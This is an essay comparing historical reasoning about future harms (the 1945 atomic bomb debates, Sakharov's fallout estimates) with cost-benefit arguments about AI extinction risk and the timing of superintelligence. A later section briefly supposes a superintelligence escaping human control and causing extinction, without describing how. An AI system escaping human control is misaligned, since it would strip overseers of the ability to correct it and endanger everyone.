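Early in 1939, Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to talk to Fermi about chain reactions. By Szilard's later account, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that uranium would release enough neutrons for one. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said he would get excited if a doctor told him he had a ten per cent chance of dying of pneumonia.

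Fermi and Rabi agreed on the probability, but Fermi was asking whether the danger was likely to be real, and Rabi was asking what to do in case it was. Both questions are reasonable, but people often think that answering the first also answers the second.

Rabi's reasoning also makes the case for acting on AI warnings depend less on premise 4. If Hubinger is right that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing humanity within a decade, the expected number of deaths is more than 800 million, and discounting at 3% for ten years would still leave about 600 million. The harm doesn't have to be near-certain to deserve attention. But Hubinger's estimate is still a personal judgement, whereas physicists soon replaced Fermi's 10% with measurements of how many neutrons fission releases.

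### The decision of 1945

During the war, insiders had to weigh the future harm they foresaw from using the bomb on Japan against the immediate harm of not using it. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), seven scientists in Chicago, including Szilard, told the government that without effective international control, an arms race was "certain to ensue" once the world learned of the bomb. They accepted that using it might save American lives, but thought the loss of trust might outweigh this, because a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would struggle to convince others that it wanted to abolish it.

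The committee thought that if control was achievable, the United States should show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If it wasn't, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the race sooner. Keeping quiet would give the Americans time to build a larger lead. The committee wrote that the lives saved later "may far outweigh the advantages to be gained by the immediate use" of the bomb.

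Five days later, four senior physicists, Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi, gave Stimson's advisers a different answer. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), a two-page note that Oppenheimer signed for the group, they said they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They admitted that their colleagues disagreed. They also recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the work before the bomb was used, and asking for suggestions about how to cooperate.

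The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016) points out that the panel considered a demonstration for the Japanese government, whereas Franck's committee had proposed one for the United Nations. An explosion on a barren island could fail to make Japan surrender and still help persuade other countries to control the bomb.

The two groups also disagreed about the future. The panel leaned towards those scientists who thought using the bomb would improve the prospects for peace. Each side claimed that its policy would be better for the future too, so the choice was not simply between present lives and future ones.

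The near-certainty of the arms race does not settle the matter either, because the race was likely whatever the United States did. The decision should have depended on how much dropping the bomb would change the risk of nuclear war. Suppose that using it at once would save 100,000 lives, and that a later nuclear war would kill 50 million people. Using it would then be a mistake if it raised the chance of such a war by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody in 1945 could have estimated so small a change, or known whether using the bomb would raise or lower the risk. The scientists could be almost certain that a race was coming and still have very little idea whether their advice would make it better or worse.

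A poll in July shows how far insiders were from agreeing. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported the votes of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory:

| Option | Share |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
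| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender before full use | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but don't use it in the war | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in the war | 2% |

The most popular option is ambiguous because a "military demonstration" could mean bombing a Japanese base. But 72% wanted to give Japan another chance to surrender after some kind of demonstration, and only 13% ruled out using the bomb in the war. The respondents had worked on the same project and knew roughly the same physics.

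*A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and still refused to surrender. Its 70 signatories, Szilard among them, included biologists, chemists and research assistants. The petition warned that the first country to use the bomb might bear responsibility for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale", but it accepted that the United States might in some circumstances have to use it.

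An earlier draft had gone further. Szilard wrote in his covering letter for that draft, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations" and that people could argue from expediency either way. Groves held the final version back until August and it never reached Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

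Stimson had shared much of the scientists' forecast, and in April he had warned Truman that the bomb might eventually destroy modern civilisation. But in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) defended its use on the grounds that it saved lives in the war. He had been told to expect more than a million American casualties, including the wounded, if the United States had to invade Japan. He argued that a shock that forced a surrender would save many times more lives, both American and Japanese, than it took. He rejected a demonstration because a dud would have been disastrous and the Americans had few bombs to spare.

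Stimson's figure is doubtful. One War Department estimate from 1945 put American deaths in an invasion at 46,000, fewer than even the lowest estimates of deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An invasion would also have killed a great many Japanese people, so he could still be right that it would have killed more people in total than the bombs did. His comparison depends more on whether invasion was the real alternative. If Japan would have surrendered soon anyway, the bombs saved far fewer lives.

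### Carbon-14 from nuclear tests

Fallout from nuclear tests is one of the clearest cases of near-certain, delayed harm. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, tried to count the victims. *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (Sakharov, 1958) was partly a reply to claims that bombs without fission would be "clean". Any nuclear explosion in the air releases neutrons that turn nitrogen into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that lasts for thousands of years. Plants take it in, and people eat the plants.

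He calculated that a bomb with the force of a million tons of TNT (one megaton) would add 0.00075 roentgen, a unit of radiation, to the dose of someone who lived through the whole period. He assumed a future population of 30 billion and about three serious cases of illness or early death per 10,000 roentgens. Multiplying these gives

30 billion × 0.00075 × 0.0003 ≈ 6,700

which Sakharov put at 6,600 victims, spread over roughly 8,000 years. Strontium and caesium in the fallout raised the total to about 10,000 per megaton. He thought countries had already tested about 50 megatons, so he expected about 500,000 victims from past tests. People often describe these as deaths, but he was also counting hereditary diseases and other illnesses.

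Some of his inputs were wrong. In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, von Hippel (2022) notes that countries had actually tested about 95 megatons by the end of 1957. The United Nations committee on radiation assumes a future population of 10 billion, a third of Sakharov's figure. But the risk of cancer from a given dose now looks several times higher than he thought, so these errors roughly cancel out. By 1980, when atmospheric testing ended, the total was 440 megatons. Scaling up Sakharov's carbon-14 estimate to that total gives about 3 million victims, and von Hippel, using newer figures, estimates 1.3 to 5.2 million.

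Both calculations assume that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Scientists can't check this directly at such low doses, because the extra cases of cancer can't be distinguished from those with other causes. If there is a safe dose, the true number of people harmed could be far lower. Better medicine could lower it too, and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is already diluting the carbon-14. So carbon-14 will almost certainly keep irradiating people for thousands of years, but it is less certain how many it will harm.

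In this case the discount rate matters much more than doubt about the probability. The table treats the 6,600 carbon-14 victims of a single megaton as spread over time in line with Sakharov's estimate of how the carbon-14 decays:

| Annual discount rate | 6,600 victims count as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,600 |
| 0.1% | about 730 |
| 1% | about 80 |
| 3% | fewer than 30 |

A government that discounted lives at 3% could treat the carbon-14 from a one-megaton test as a minor harm, but Sakharov did not discount future deaths. He wrote that the moral problem was that nobody could punish the crime, because nobody could prove that radiation had caused any particular death, and that future generations were defenceless "against our acts". He also rejected the argument that tests were harmless because natural radiation was greater. He said the same reasoning would make war normal, because the two world wars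 had added less than 10% to the century's death rate.

Sakharov's calculation did not stop the tests, and hardly anyone in the West noticed his article. Khrushchev thought large explosions were important for deterrence. When Sakharov argued against more of them, Khrushchev said he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov. In 1961 and 1962, the Soviet Union and the United States tested weapons totaling 264 megatons. At 10,000 victims per megaton, those tests would eventually harm more than 2.6 million people.

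Sakharov had more success when negotiations for a test ban stalled over how many inspections to allow for suspected underground tests. He urged the Soviet government to accept a ban on all other tests, and in 1963 it did. Von Hippel also credits worldwide protests and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty prevented most of the harm while letting the United States and the Soviet Union keep their bombs and go on testing underground. Because neither country gave up much, the treaty doesn't show that governments will make large sacrifices for people who aren't born yet.

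### How much to spend on AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much a country should spend to reduce the risk of AI killing everyone, even if it cares only about people already alive. He starts from the $10 million or so that US agencies use as the value of preventing one death. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is between 5% and 6% of GDP a year.

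That is the most such a country should pay to remove the whole risk, but real spending would remove only some of it. In the main version of Jones's model, half of the 1% risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. In the March 2025 draft, Jones concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them.

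These results don't fit the draft's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and remove a third of a percentage point of risk, worth about $33,000. The model seems to measure spending in decades of income but the value of a life in single years of income, which makes safety look a tenth as expensive as it is. With the same assumptions and matching units, even spending 1% of GDP a year would cost more than it is worth, at $8,500 per person over ten years for a risk reduction worth about $3,300.

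There is still a case for spending, but it depends more on the size of the risk than Jones suggests. Ignoring discounting and growth, 1% of GDP would be worth spending if the initial risk were above about 2.5%. The median AI researcher in Katja Grace's survey said 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Smaller budgets are much easier to justify if the first projects are the most effective. A $1 billion programme that lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point would save an expected 3,400 American lives, worth $34 billion. But nobody knows whether a given programme would achieve even that.

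None of this relies on counting people who don't exist yet. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes. They worry that arguments from the vast number of possible future people would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, and that democratic governments can't base policy on such arguments.

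### The cost of waiting

Delay has a cost too if superintelligence would cure diseases. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only people alive now, whose remaining life expectancy he puts at 40 years. If superintelligence worked well and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone instead. Launching it now, as opposed to never, raises life expectancy if

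(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The formula measures only average life expectancy, so it doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The 97% limit also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. If people discount their own future years at 3%, the limit falls from 97% to about 44% on Bostrom's assumptions about death rates, because most of the extra years are far away. Discounting favours caution here because it mainly shrinks a future benefit, whereas it usually makes future harms look less important.

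Bostrom then assumes that safety improves over time. In his models, if the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible. If the risk is higher, it is better to wait, though usually for less than ten years. In many versions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers can learn the most once they have the real system to study.

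The basic model overstates the harm of a short wait. It assumes a constant death rate, so a life expectancy of 40 years means that 2.5% of people die each year. But Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Suppose a year of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4%, raising the chance of success from 95% to 96%, a relative gain of about 1%. That gain would justify the wait if 0.75% of people die that year before they can benefit, but not if 2.5% do.

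People also have different interests in the timing. Someone who is 85 and ill might reasonably accept a large risk for a chance at a cure, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait decades. A launch would expose both to the same risk. Leaving out future generations also removes the biggest reason for patience, since extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Bostrom argued in 2003 that once we count those people, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

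In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter expected people to quote it in support of acceleration even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the paper's narrow viewpoint as a complete ethical position, and that studying one part of a complicated question at a time is useful. That is fair, but he chose the part most favourable to building superintelligence soon.

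Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer. *The AI Dilemma*, a post that extends this work, shows that the case for accepting high risks weakens if society can pause to work on safety and the economy can grow without advanced AI. Comparing the gamble only with getting nothing therefore overstates its value.

### Present harms from AI

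Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of catastrophe don't distract readers from harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring, but the warnings could still distract governments. Premise 4 partly supports critics who worry about this. A present harm is certain and immediate, so it should count in full.

One reply is that many policies would help with both kinds of harm. A regulator needs technical staff and a legal right to see how a system works, whether it is inspecting a hiring system or a frontier model. Outside testing and mandatory accident reporting also help with both kinds of harm.

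When the two do compete, it makes more sense to compare what the next dollar or hour would achieve than to ask which problem is bigger. Preventing extinction is more important than fixing hiring software, but if nobody knows how to reduce the risk of extinction further, the next dollar should go to fixing the software. Work on present harms has an advantage because people can check whether it succeeded.

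Calculations with tiny probabilities can also go badly wrong. Suppose $100 million would certainly save 500 people today. Spending it on preventing extinction instead would save more lives in expectation if it lowered the risk by more than about 1 in 16 million. No one can measure a change that small, so supporters of an extinction-prevention project can always claim that it would achieve one. Premise 4 avoids this problem because it covers only near-certain harms, but this also excludes most warnings about AI catastrophe.

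Sakharov's point that future generations are defenceless is a reason to give future harm more weight, because people not yet born can't vote or sue. But people harmed by AI today are often poorly placed to defend themselves too. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring system may never learn that the decision was unfair, much as nobody will know which cancers carbon-14 caused.

### Whether any AI harm is near-certain

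Some harms from AI are about as certain as the harm from fallout. Power stations that burn gas or coal to run data centres put fine particles into the air, and scientists estimate the resulting deaths much as Sakharov estimated deaths from fallout, by multiplying a small risk by a large population. Criminals will certainly keep using AI for fraud, and driverless cars will kill some people even if they kill fewer than human drivers would. Premise 4 applies to all of these harms, but they are much smaller than the catastrophe AI insiders warn about, and governments already have ways of dealing with pollution, fraud and car crashes.

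Human extinction from superintelligence isn't near-certain in the same sense as the harm Sakharov calculated. He knew how many neutrons a bomb released and what they did to nitrogen. Even his most doubtful step, from radiation dose to disease, rested on animal experiments and records of radiologists' health. Nobody can observe how often a superintelligence escapes human control, because nobody is known to have built one. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster would be almost certain if someone built one with anything like present methods, but they base this on argument rather than measurement. Nuclear tests were also already happening when Sakharov wrote, whereas superintelligence may not be built for a long time, or ever.

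The AI harms that meet premise 4's condition are fairly ordinary, and extinction, the harm that motivates the argument, isn't among them. People who fear extinction are better off using Rabi's reasoning. They then have to defend the probability they assign to extinction, and they can't ask others to accept unlimited sacrifices.

### When a mistake is permanent

Waiting is most valuable when a mistake is permanent and the delay will produce useful information. Suppose a new AI system has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case launching it is worth 100 units, and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 500. Launching now has an expected value of 40, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the system is safe, and would cost 5 units of lost benefit. The developer could then launch only a safe system:

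| | Launch now | Test for a year first |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake is permanent | 40 | 85.5 |
| Developer can withdraw the system after losing 20 | 88 | 85.5 |

In the first row, delaying is much better than launching at once, though launching at once would still be better than doing nothing. In the second row, delaying is slightly worse, because the developer can learn just as much by launching and can correct a mistake with little loss. Jones cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who likewise find that delaying adoption of a technology can be best when its harm is irreversible.

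A year of waiting in which nobody learned anything would lower the value of a permanent launch from 40 to 35.5. Testing is also useless if the developer will launch regardless of the results, as Bostrom points out about his own model of safety tests. In that model, the best policy is to launch early if a system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing.

Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to irreversibility, since someone who dies while waiting for a cure can't come back. Stimson could have said the same about soldiers who died while the government considered a demonstration. But if a delay leads to deaths, the survivors can still change their minds, whereas extinction would leave no one to do so.

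A country that stopped nuclear tests could easily start again, as the Soviet Union did in 1961. But the carbon-14 released by the tests can't be recovered, and about 90% of the radiation dose from it will come after 2050.
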